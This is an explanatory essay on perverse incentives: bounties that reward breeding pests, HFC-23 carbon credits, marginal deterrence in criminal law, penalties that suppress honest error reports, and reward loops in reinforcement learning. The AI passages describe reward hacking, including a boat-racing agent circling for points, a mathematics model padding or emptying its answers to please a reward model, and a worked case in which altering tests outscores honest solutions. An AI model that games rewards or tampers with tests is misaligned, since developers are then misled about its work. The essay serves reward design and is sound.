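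Sir Joseph Fayrer, who presided over the India Office's Medical Board, returned to the subject in 1891 and wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes" because they took so long to grow. He thought that m was larger than any likely p. The Friends of Snakes Society finds Fayrer especially credible because he favoured killing snakes. But he also favoured bounties, which gave him a reason to dismiss an objection to them.

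The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001, after a story in which a bounty on cobras led people to breed them and then release them when the bounty ended. The society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or of a prosecution for running one. Small-scale breeding could have gone unrecorded, but none of the documents the society quotes mentions a mass release, without which the bounty would not have increased the number of wild cobras.

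### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in colonial Hanoi feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread bubonic plague, so they offered a few cents for each rat tail that people brought to a police station. The historian Michael Vann, who researched the episode in archives in France and Vietnam, describes it in an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. He found daily tallies of dead rats for April to July, which start at a few hundred, soon reach 7,000 to 14,000 on many days, and eventually fall to zero. The highest was 20,112 on 21 June, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*.

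After three months, the officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. They also found a smuggling network that brought rats into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

Paying for tails made the cycle unusually cheap. A rat without a tail can still breed, so a catcher who released it preserved his future supply. Its young found food in the sewers, so his only cost was catching the rat and cutting off its tail, which could be less than even a bounty of a few cents.

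This is much better evidence of a cycle than anything in the cobra story. It is harder to say whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats, because the tallies recorded supposed kills and not the living population, and some catchers presumably did kill their rats. The officials concluded that quarantining the sick and burning their belongings worked better against plague, though these measures angered the city's residents.

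### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The largest documented case began under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Polluters in richer countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions.

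Some of the projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). By July 2015 the scheme had issued 540 million credits to 19 such projects.

River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, an article critical of the scheme, puts the payment for destroying the waste gas at around $140,000 a tonne, 70 times what incineration cost the factories, which implies a cost of about $2,000 a tonne. A factory that generated 3 tonnes of waste gas for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant would therefore receive $4,200 in credits for each tonne of refrigerant and spend $60 on incineration. It could sell the refrigerant at a loss of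 up to $4,140 a tonne and still break even.

Regulators foresaw the danger and set two limits, described in a note by a panel of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body. A factory could claim credits only for refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in 2000–2004. The ratio of waste gas to refrigerant used to calculate credits was capped at 3% or the factory's lowest annual ratio in that period, whichever was lower. Munnings and colleagues add that factories that had operated for less than three years in that period could not take part, so the scheme didn't reward anyone for building a new one. But regulators had announced the programme in 2003 and based the limits on data through 2004, which gave factories time to increase their waste before the limits were fixed.

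The limits also gave factories a target. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, analysed data from the registered projects and found that factories generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several factories' annual output, previously lower or more variable, matched the amount eligible for credits. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, rejected the criticism.

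These patterns are strong evidence that the payments changed production. They don't establish that the scheme increased emissions, because the factories incinerated the extra gas. The harm comes from selling the credits. If a factory makes an extra tonne of waste gas and destroys it, the atmosphere is no better off, but a buyer can now emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide that it would otherwise have had to cut. Emissions fall, however, if a factory destroys gas that it would otherwise have released and earns no credits for doing so, for instance because its output has grown beyond the limit.

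Munnings and colleagues compared these two effects for 12 projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. The result depends on how much HFC-23 the factories would have released without the scheme, so they tried three assumptions. The figures below are in tonnes of HFC-23 and use the limits regulators actually set.

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited but not a real reduction | Real reduction but not credited | Net change in emissions |
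|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They think the true effect was probably close to zero, as in the middle row. About 14% of the credits in that row were for reductions that never happened, but reductions that earned no credits made up for them. An offset scheme is meant to make emissions cuts cheaper while keeping total emissions the same, so on this estimate the scheme did not work against its goal.

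However, the estimate depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. The intermediate one is based on one expert's view of how fast a typical factory's emissions would have grown. Two factories cut their refrigerant output sharply once they had used up their credit allowance. If neither would have released any HFC-23 without the scheme, the middle row becomes an increase of 2,736 tonnes. The low assumption is also weak because it requires factories to have started installing incinerators unprompted, and Munnings and colleagues knew of none in developing countries that had.

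The case for inversion is stronger in Russia, where factories earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports the findings of Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, who studied four Russian factories. The host country approved its own projects, and safeguards against excess waste were dropped at three of the factories and never applied at the fourth. At one factory, the generation rate of another potent waste gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from a historical rate of 2% to 16.9%. If the rate would otherwise have stayed at 2%, then 14.9 of every 16.9 tonnes the factory destroyed at the higher rate, or 88%, existed only because of the credits.

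The four factories had earned 54 million credits by 2015. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss acknowledged that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the increase in production as soon as credits became available. Still, such a large increase at that moment is hard to explain by demand for the factories' ordinary products. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two of the factories produced more waste gas without a corresponding rise in output of their main product.

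### Why the payments were hard to stop

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that better information alone would not have prevented the cycle. A factory might emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 10 tonnes with one. If no credits were available, its owner would invest in something cleaner instead, which the board that issues the credits would also prefer. But if the owner runs the factory anyway, refusing credits leads to 100 tonnes of emissions and granting them leads to 10. The board therefore grants them, and the owner, expecting this, runs the factory. The board ends up rewarding an increase in emissions even if it knows exactly what would have happened without the scheme.

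Calel's argument applies when the owner bears little of the cost of pollution, abatement is cheap and effective, and the board cannot commit itself in advance. In practice, regulators partly did commit themselves, by excluding new factories from the start and later tightening the rules for old ones.

The crediting method for HFC-23 was suspended in 2010. CDM Watch (2011), a group that had campaigned against the credits, reported that a UN panel then proposed lowering the maximum waste ratio from 3% to 1% or 1.4%, and the revised method used 1%. At the earlier prices, this would have cut a factory's credit income from $4,200 to $1,400 per tonne of refrigerant, while incineration cost $20. Making HFC-23 in order to be paid for destroying it became less profitable but could easily remain worthwhile. Existing projects also kept the old rules until their current crediting periods ended, according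 to a campaign release carried by PR Newswire.

Other governments reduced what the credits were worth. China had taxed the revenue at 65% since 2005. New Zealand stopped companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. As in the cobra story, ending the payments could release what they were meant to reduce, because a factory that no longer earned credits might switch off its incinerator. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the projects would emit the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme.

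### Loops in reinforcement learning

A trained system can exploit the same kind of cycle when its score rewards a repeatable event. Each cycle mainly uses up time the system could have spent earning reward some other way.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but trained it on the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

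The agent failed at the researchers' goal, but OpenAI compared it with human players and not with an untrained agent, which probably would not have finished the race either. Training on the score may therefore have made the agent neither better nor worse at racing.

Designers can create a loop themselves when they add intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, a practice called reward shaping. If an agent must ride a bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away, it may fall off thousands of times before it gets there by chance. A designer might therefore give it one point for every metre it moves closer. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, with no extra reward for arriving. But if the agent loses no points for moving away, it can ride in a circle 20 metres across, earn about 20 points on the half of each lap that brings it closer, and pass 1,000 points after about 50 laps.

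Language models can similarly earn more reward by adding unnecessary steps to their reasoning. A process reward model scores each step, and the usual training method credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of the steps that follow. If every step scores 0.5, a four-step answer earns 2 points and a ten-step answer earns 5, even if the extra steps add nothing.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics. Their reward model gave high scores to opening steps in which the language model set out its thinking, and low scores to mistaken steps in the solution. The language model learned to write the thinking and skip the solution. Training collapsed by the 25th round, and by the 80th the model was worse at mathematics than before training, with its average on the same five benchmarks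 down from 39.5 to around 30. Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step, which extra steps cannot raise. The best version trained this way averaged 49.3, or 53.3 with the answer checks. Without those checks, the model began around round 270 to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you.", which the reward model rated highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. Using the lowest score may also favour shorter answers, since every step is another chance to score badly. In a different variant, a correction that penalised answers with more steps led the model to put everything into one very long step.

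By the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of systems that met the literal terms of a task without achieving its purpose, though a list of failures can't show how common they are. *Specification gaming* attributes the CoastRunners behaviour to badly designed shaping rewards and mentions that one class of them, potential-based rewards, avoids the problem.

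### Paying for the net change

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out this remedy in 1999. The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that it is −1,000 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each move then earns the change in Φ:

reward for a move = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state).

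Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

All the terms between the first and last cancel. If the agent returns to where it started, the two remaining terms are equal, so the loop earns zero. A lap on the bicycle now earns 20 points on the way toward the goal and loses 20 on the way away from it. The whole trip to the goal earns 1,000 points by any route.

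Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t moves in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. The shaping reward for a move then has to be γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), and the discounted total of these rewards is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). A loop may no longer earn exactly zero, but if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an attempt can end, every complete attempt from the same starting point gets the same total, −Φ(s₀). The shaping rewards then cannot change which policy is best, and only give the agent earlier information about which moves are promising.

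For the same reason, potential-based shaping rewards can't replace a reward for reaching the goal or fix a main reward that is wrong. In CoastRunners the game's score was the whole reward, so adding potential-based shaping would have left the lagoon as attractive as before. The researchers would have had to reward finishing the race and use progress along the course as the potential.

The idea could also apply to reasoning steps. Suppose each step were scored by how much it changed the estimated chance that the model would reach the right answer. Raising that chance from 20% to 90% would give a total score of 0.7, whether the model took three steps or thirty. Padding would add nothing unless it wrongly raised the estimate.

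An institution can do the equivalent by charging as much for creating a unit as it pays for removing one. If the rabbit district charged $6 for every rabbit born in a hutch and paid $6 for every one killed, breeders would lose the $4 they spend on each cycle. Hunters could still collect $6 for a wild rabbit. Drinks companies and governments use the same principle when they add a deposit to the price of a bottle and refund it on return, so nobody profits from buying bottles just to hand them back.

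If a factory were charged for every tonne of HFC-23 it generated and paid the same amount for every tonne it destroyed, it would in effect be charged for what it released. A factory that generated 30 tonnes and destroyed 28 would pay for two. It would have a strong reason to run its incinerator and no reason to generate more waste.

A charge of p on each unit created cancels the bounty only if the overseer observes creation as reliably as removal. If the overseer detects only a share q of the units created, the expected charge on each is qp, and the cycle is still profitable whenever (1 − q)p exceeds its cost, m + r. With a $6 bounty, a $1 cost per cycle and half of all births detected, a breeder makes an average of $2 per animal. Raising the charge to p/q, here $12, removes the gain if breeders respond to the average charge, but no charge works if the overseer cannot find the hutches at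 all.

Hanoi's officials could hardly have recorded the birth of every rat, but they could have estimated the number of living rats in each district and paid the catchers when it fell. The estimate would have included rats whose tails had been cut off. But one catcher among thousands has little effect on a district's total, so a shared payment would have given each catcher much less reason to hunt.

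An overseer that knows what removal requires can pay for the equipment instead of paying by the unit. Calel suggests funding HFC-23 incinerators directly, as do Munnings and colleagues, who estimate that each costs about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. A factory would then receive no more money for generating more waste. However, governments or a fund would have to provide the money, which under the credit scheme came from polluters who got credits in return.

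## Penalties that make a worse act the better choice

Penalties can work against their goals, as the payments to Hanoi's rat catchers and the refrigerant factories did. Someone who is about to break a rule, or already has, can often choose between a lesser offence and a greater one. If both carry the same penalty, it gives them no reason to stop at the lesser. Marginal deterrence is the extra penalty for the worse act.

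The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that punishments should become more severe as crimes do more damage and as the temptation to commit them grows. If two crimes do unequal damage but carry equal punishment, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" when it brings more advantage. He thought a legislator did not need an exact scale, as long as it kept the main divisions in the right order. Jeremy Bentham approved of the principle but complained in *The Rationale of Punishment* that it was "more oracular than instructive" until someone explained how to work out the proportion.

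The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that punishment should be limited to preserve marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser crime rather than a worse one. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Expected punishment is roughly the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction counts as $100. Severe punishment therefore looks like a cheap way to deter crime, because raising the fine costs almost nothing, while catching more offenders is expensive. Gary Becker, whose earlier theory Stigler was building on, had limited punishment by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, but Stigler doubted that society puts any positive value on what a murderer gets out of a murder.

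### When the greater offence wins

Let g be the gain from an offence, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty. The offence is then worth g − pF to the agent. Using L for the lesser offence and G for the greater, the agent prefers the greater when

g_G − g_L > p_G F_G − p_L F_L.

The left side is the extra gain from the worse act, and the right side is the marginal deterrence. If both acts carry the same penalty and the same chance of punishment, the right side is zero, and any extra gain makes the worse act the better choice.

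Suppose a thief can steal a bicycle worth $200 or a van worth $1,000. The figures are invented.

| Fines | Chance of being fined | Net gain, bicycle | Net gain, van | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for a bicycle, $6,000 for a van | 20% for both | +$100 | −$200 | Bicycle |
| $900 for either | 20% for both | +$20 | +$820 | Van |
| $500 for a bicycle, $6,000 for a van | 20% for a bicycle, 5% for a van | +$100 | +$700 | Van |
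| $6,000 for either | 20% for both | −$1,000 | −$200 | Neither |

In the third row the fines are as steep as in the first, but van thieves are harder to catch, which is enough to change the choice. In the last row a flat fine works well because it is high enough to deter both thefts. Marginal deterrence matters for people who steal despite the penalty. If someone takes the bicycle anyway, on impulse, and the fine is $6,000 however much he steals, taking the van as well doesn't raise his expected fine unless it makes him easier to catch.

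Stigler concludes that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the seriousness of the offence. He expects the state to pursue major offenders harder, but he also notes that repeat offenders are more likely to be caught, which gives thieves a reason to make rare attempts at very large sums. If each offence has a probability p of detection, the probability of being caught at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, someone who steals $100 ten times has a 65% chance of being caught, while someone who steals $1,000 once has a 10% chance.

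Enforcement agencies can make this worse if their own incentives are poor. Stigler's example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which accounted for its work on fur and textile labelling in 1966 by reporting that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases. An agency whose budget depends on such totals has a reason to pursue many easy cases, which would make the worst offenders less likely to be caught than the minor ones.

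Convicting innocent people also weakens deterrence. If courts impose a $1,000 fine on 30% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, committing the crime raises a person's expected fine by only $200, from $100 to $300.

All of this treats a penalty only as a loss, though a fine can also change how people understand the act. Multiplying the penalty by its probability, as Stigler does, is also only a first approximation, since some people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of disaster and others won't.

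### The rising of 209 BC

The best-known story about a lack of marginal deterrence comes from the end of China's Qin dynasty. In the late summer of 209 BC, the government sent 900 conscripts to guard the northern frontier at Yuyang. Chen Sheng and Wu Guang were among the unit leaders. Heavy rain blocked the road. Sima Qian told the story about a century later in the *Shiji*, and a later dynastic history, the *Han shu*, has a parallel version (Chinese Text Project, *Chen Sheng Xiang Ji Zhuan*). In the *Han shu* version, the two men calculated that they had already missed their deadline, for which the legal penalty was beheading. They reasoned that they would die whether they fled or rebelled, so they might as well die for their country.

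The Qin government was the overseer, a guarded frontier was its goal and punctual arrival was the proxy. Suppose that Chen and Wu thought arriving late meant certain execution and rebelling meant a 90% chance of it. Rebellion was then the safer choice, even ignoring anything they might gain. If the penalty for lateness had been a fine, rebelling would have meant giving up near-certain survival for a 90% chance of death. If the story is accurate, a penalty meant to get guards to the frontier led 900 of them to rebel. People on their own side killed Chen and Wu within months, but others continued the revolt and the dynasty fell a few years later.

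Excavated legal texts give reasons to doubt it. In 1975, archaeologists found more than a thousand bamboo slips at Shuihudi, in the tomb of a man who had served the Qin administration. The statutes on labour service among them set fines, not death, for some labourers who arrived late. *Statutes on Corvée Labor in the Yuelu Academy Qin Dynasty Bamboo Slip* translates a rule from another collection of Qin slips. If a labourer's parent, grandparent, wife or child died, officials were to send him home for the funeral and extend his schedule so that he could finish his service afterwards. The rule doesn't mention rain, but it fits poorly with a government that beheaded workers for any delay.

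Chen's men, however, were on their way to garrison duty, and the fines may have applied only to labourers. Since the 1930s many historians have followed Hamaguchi Shigekuni, who distinguished a month of labour each year in a man's home county from a year guarding the frontier. In a re-examination of Qin labour and military service, *秦代徭役・兵役制度の再檢討*, Miyake (2019) reports that later scholars criticised Hamaguchi's scheme from many angles but largely kept this outline. If the two duties were separate, lateness could have been punished more harshly for garrison duty, since leaving the frontier unguarded was more dangerous than delaying construction.

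The wording of the statutes is unclear about whom they covered. Qi Jiwei (2024), in *秦汉“徭”制补说*, finds that *yao*, the Chinese term for labour service, had a narrow sense that applied mainly to commoners and a broad sense that also included work by officials and convicts. Qi adds that many questions about the system remain in dispute because the histories that survived by copying cover it so briefly.

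Law from the early Han dynasty, which succeeded the Qin, makes it plausible that Chen and Wu thought running away would be fatal. A table of crimes and punishments in *Law, State, and Society in Early Imperial China* (Barbieri-Low and Yates, 2015) lists desertion by a garrison conscript directly after two other crimes, forging the emperor's seals and crossing the frontier to commit robbery. But Qin law may have differed, and this evidence concerns desertion, not lateness. If they could have arrived late and paid a fine, the severity of the penalty for desertion would not have forced them to rebel.

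The historian may also have shaped the conversation itself. Tong (2021) argues in *Framing the Qin collapse* that the *Shiji* tells a consistent story of the dynasty's fall because Sima Qian, his father Sima Tan, or both carefully edited their sources to fit their own ideas. The early Han writer Jia Yi had blamed the fall partly on severe punishment, and a revolt caused by a death penalty for delays in bad weather fits that explanation almost too well.

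Chen and Wu had other reasons to rebel. In the same passage, Chen Sheng says that the whole realm has long suffered under Qin and that the emperor is a younger son with no right to the throne. In *“天下苦秦”辨*, an essay on that complaint, Chen Suzhen (2019) points out that the Qin heartland did not rebel and that the leaders who used the slogan all commanded troops of Chu, a kingdom Qin had conquered. People in Chu still resented the fate of their King Huai, who had gone to Qin and never returned. The penalty for lateness can't explain why the revolt was strongest in Chu if it was the same throughout the empire.

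Chen and Wu acted on the penalty they expected, and they may have been wrong about it. They also had a motive to make the law sound as harsh as possible, because they needed 900 frightened men to follow them. The story illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is weak evidence that equal penalties caused the revolt.

### When there is no penalty left to add

Many American states passed three-strikes laws in the 1990s. These impose very long sentences, often life, on people convicted of a third serious offence. Under the broadest versions, a fairly minor third felony could bring the same sentence as a violent one.

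Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man with two convictions is caught stealing and has a 60% chance of being convicted on a witness's evidence. Attacking the witness would halve that chance. Under ordinary sentencing, he would get 2 years if convicted of the theft alone, or 20 if convicted of the attack as well. His expected sentence is 1.2 years if he leaves the witness alone and 6 years if he attacks, so he has a strong reason not to attack. Under a three-strikes law, he would get 25 years if convicted either way, so attacking the witness lowers his expected sentence from 15 years to 7.5.

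An added penalty for the attack would deter it only if the total sentence were more than double the one for theft, because the attack halves the chance of conviction. That would be over 50 years, and a man of 40 is unlikely to live long enough to serve it. The death penalty in the Qin story creates a similar problem. Once the lesser offence carries the most severe penalty available, the overseer can create marginal deterrence only by making the greater offence easier to catch or by reducing the penalty for the lesser one.

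A three-strikes law may still reduce harm overall, because it also deters some people from committing a third offence at all. For example, a group of people with two convictions might commit 60 thefts and 10 violent robberies a year under ordinary sentencing, but 25 thefts and 15 robberies under the new law. Total offences fall from 70 to 40. If a robbery does h times as much harm as a theft, total harm goes from 60 + 10h to 25 + 15h, so the law increases total harm only if h is greater than 7. An overseer who only counted offences would judge the law a large success whether or not total harm had risen.

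Real crime statistics are harder to interpret than these. Crime fell across the United States during the 1990s, including in states without such laws, so comparing a state before and after its law reveals little. Long sentences also prevent crime by keeping people in prison, which can hide a shift towards violence among those still free. A useful comparison would separate people with two convictions from those with one or none, because the flattened penalty applies only to the first group. It would also track the types of offences each group commits, as well as the total.

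### Felling trees before the birds arrive

A penalty can also apply to a lesser harm but not to a greater one. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird of the southeastern United States, nests in holes it makes in old living pines. The Endangered Species Act can restrict logging on private land where the birds live. Landowners who let their pines grow old provide habitat but risk these restrictions. They can avoid that risk by felling the trees before any birds arrive, which destroys the habitat.

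Take an owner whose pines would sell for $100,000 now or, in today's money, $150,000 in twenty years. If woodpeckers move in first, the restrictions reduce the later value to $30,000. With a probability q of that happening, waiting is worth

150,000 − 120,000q.

The owner does better to wait only if q is below about 42%. Without restrictions, waiting would be better whatever the birds did. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The owners closest to existing colonies have the most to fear, and their land is where old trees would be most useful to the birds.

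Restrictions save some occupied trees that owners would otherwise have felled, but they also lead some owners to fell trees before birds move in. The law still helps the birds if most owners far from colonies behave as before and most occupied trees survive. It works against its goal if the early felling destroys more habitat than the law protects.

Early felling alone would not prove that owners were avoiding the law, because owners also fell young trees when they need money or when timber prices are high. Comparing similar forests at different distances from known colonies would give stronger evidence, since it would show whether the trees nearest the birds were felled younger. That comparison could still mislead if land near colonies differed in soil, ownership or access to sawmills.

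Federal officials later offered landowners safe-harbour agreements. An owner agrees to maintain or improve habitat, and in return the government promises not to add restrictions if more birds arrive. The owner remains responsible for the birds that were there at the start. In the example, an owner with no birds could wait for the full $150,000 whatever the value of q. New birds have less protection under an agreement, because the owner may eventually fell the trees they have settled in, but without it the owner might have felled those trees twenty years earlier.

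### A clock that charges by the second

Developers who use reinforcement learning often want an agent to finish quickly, so they subtract a little from its score at every step. This can make failing early the best available policy.

Consider a simple invented game in which a simulated wolf chases a sheep. The wolf gets 10 points for a catch and −1 for running into a rock, and either event ends the attempt. It also loses 0.1 points a second for up to 20 seconds, after which the attempt ends anyway. Suppose that successful hunts take 10 seconds on average, so they score 9, and that unsuccessful ones run the full 20 seconds and score −2. If the wolf catches the sheep with probability q, hunting scores on average

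9q − 2(1 − q) = 11q − 2.

Running straight into a rock scores −1, so hunting has a better average score only if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Early in training, the wolf may catch the sheep in only 5% of its hunts, for an average of −1.45. Training will then favour crashing if the wolf happens to try it.

The developer wanted the wolf to catch sheep quickly. Without the time penalty, a wolf that neither caught a sheep nor crashed would score 0, while a crash would still score −1, so training would discourage crashing. The time penalty can therefore turn a wolf that sometimes catches sheep into one that never does. A skilled wolf with a 50% success rate would average 3.5 points under the same rules, but a wolf that crashes immediately gets no practice, so training may never find that better policy.

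This failure can occur only because the wolf can end the attempt early. If every attempt lasted exactly 20 seconds, the time penalty would lower every score by 2 points and leave the order of the options unchanged. The penalty also doesn't cancel out as potential-based shaping does, because its total depends on how long the attempt lasts and not just on where it starts and finishes.

Let c be the charge per second, T the time limit and k the penalty for a crash. The worst a wolf can do without crashing is −cT, so deliberate crashing never pays if

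k > cT.

Here cT is 2 points, and a crash penalty of 3 would be enough. Alternatively, when the wolf crashes, the developer could also deduct the time penalty for the remaining seconds. Crashing would then no longer reduce the time penalty, and a wolf that crashed at the start would lose 1 point for the crash and the full 2 points for time.

Like a severe law, a much larger crash penalty discourages the useful activity along with the harmful one. Suppose the 5% wolf still has a 5% chance of a catch, but may also hit a rock by accident as soon as it starts moving. Standing still guarantees it −2. With a 3-point crash penalty, hunting is better until the chance of an accident exceeds 55%, but a 10-point penalty lowers that threshold to about 7%.

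Developers can also reward speed without penalizing each second. If a catch after t seconds earns 10 × 0.95ᵗ points, it is worth 7.7 points after 5 seconds and 3.6 after 20. The wolf has a reason to hurry, but it scores 0 if it fails to catch anything, so it gains nothing by crashing to end the attempt early.

### Scores that stop getting worse

A developer may clip a score, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, so that a few extreme results don't dominate training. Once the score reaches the lower limit, further harm doesn't reduce it. Suppose a simulated delivery robot loses 1 point per broken parcel and gains half a point for arriving early. Driving carefully breaks one parcel and scores −1, while driving fast breaks six, arrives early and scores −5.5. If the developer clips the damage penalty at −1, the fast drive scores −0.5 and becomes the better choice. Capping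 only the high scores would have avoided this, because each additional broken parcel would still lower the score.

The worst-step rule that Cheng and colleagues used to stop their mathematics model from padding its answers has a similar floor. An answer whose worst step scores 0.1 gets the same total whether it has one such step or five, so the rule gives the model no reason to limit the damage after a bad mistake. This may matter little in mathematics, where one serious mistake can ruin a solution, but it would matter more in a task such as editing a company's files, where ten mistaken deletions are much worse than one.

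Pass/fail scoring is the extreme case. Automatic checkers for programming tasks often give 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that fails one test out of fifty gets the same score as an empty file, though a programmer could probably fix it in minutes. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, they all score 0, so training on those scores cannot favor the nearly correct ones.

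Giving every failure the same score can also favour tampering. A model might solve a hard problem honestly 10% of the time, but get away with altering the tests 30% of the time. If honest solutions and undetected tampering score 1, while honest failures and detected tampering score 0, tampering averages 0.3 and honest work 0.1. Detection doesn't remove this advantage because getting caught scores no worse than failing honestly.

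If detected tampering instead scored −f, its average would be 0.3 − 0.7f, which is below 0.1 once f is more than about 0.29. Clipping scores between 0 and 1 would cancel this deduction. On an easier problem that the model solves honestly half the time, honest work would already score higher, so no deduction would be needed. Tampering has the largest advantage over honest work on problems the model can rarely solve, which are also the ones where developers have the most to gain from further training.

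Partial credit is another way to separate the failures. If the score is the share of tests passed and honest attempts pass 60% on average, honest work averages 0.6 and beats tampering without any deduction. But the share of tests passed is a new proxy. A model could raise it by writing special cases for the easiest tests without solving the real problem, so the developer would need to weight each test by how much it matters to a working program.

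## Penalties that fall on honest reports

An overseer can only penalize faults they know about. A hospital manager seldom watches a nurse measure a dose, and learns of most mistakes because someone on the ward reports them. If the manager disciplines nurses for reported mistakes, nurses can avoid punishment by making fewer mistakes or, more easily, by reporting fewer, and the number of recorded mistakes falls either way.

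### Fewer recorded errors and more real ones

Actual errors can rise at the same time, because a ward learns from the errors it hears about. Suppose a ward would make M errors a month if it never learned from any of them, and staff report a share s of the errors they make. Each report leads somebody to fix a cause, such as two similar-looking bottles on the same shelf, which prevents k other errors. The number of actual errors, N, is then M − ksN, which rearranges to

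N = M / (1 + ks).

In this invented example, each report prevents one other error (k = 1). Discipline makes the nurses more careful, which lowers M from 120 to 110, but may also make them less willing to report.

| Policy | M | Share reported | Actual errors | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discipline | 120 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Discipline, reporting unchanged | 110 | 50% | 73 | 37 |
| Discipline, reporting collapses | 110 | 10% | 100 | 10 |

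In the last row, recorded errors have fallen by 75% and actual errors have risen by 25%. The manager sees only the recorded errors, so would probably extend the policy to other wards. Discipline reduces actual errors only if nurses keep reporting more than 37.5% of them.

The inversion depends on the ward learning from reports. If k were zero, discipline would cut actual errors from 120 to 110, no matter how few the nurses reported. The manager would overestimate this improvement.

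### Drug errors in eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, expected better-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that they had more recorded errors. For six months, trained investigators visited eight units in two teaching hospitals every day, read patients' charts and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting both errors that harmed patients and errors that could have.

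Edmondson compared these rates with a staff survey, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A unit's error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with their rating of the unit's performance.

Either the better-led units made more mistakes or their staff were more open about them. Edmondson favours the second explanation, and the correlations between coaching and errors support her. The correlation was 0.79 for errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian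 unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Eight units is a small sample, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had only a 0.55 correlation with the error rate, which was not significant. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors staff made from those investigators detected. Her study is good evidence that a low count of recorded errors can be a bad sign, but it can't show whether the punitive units harmed more patients, so it doesn't establish inversion.

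A hospital can reduce the problem by counting errors without relying on staff reports. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites research at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. At that level of reporting, if staff began to report two errors in every thousand instead of one, the recorded error rate would double without any change in safety.

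### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms, began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and reporting a poor one could look like disloyalty. In 1959 Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the campaign in a private letter.

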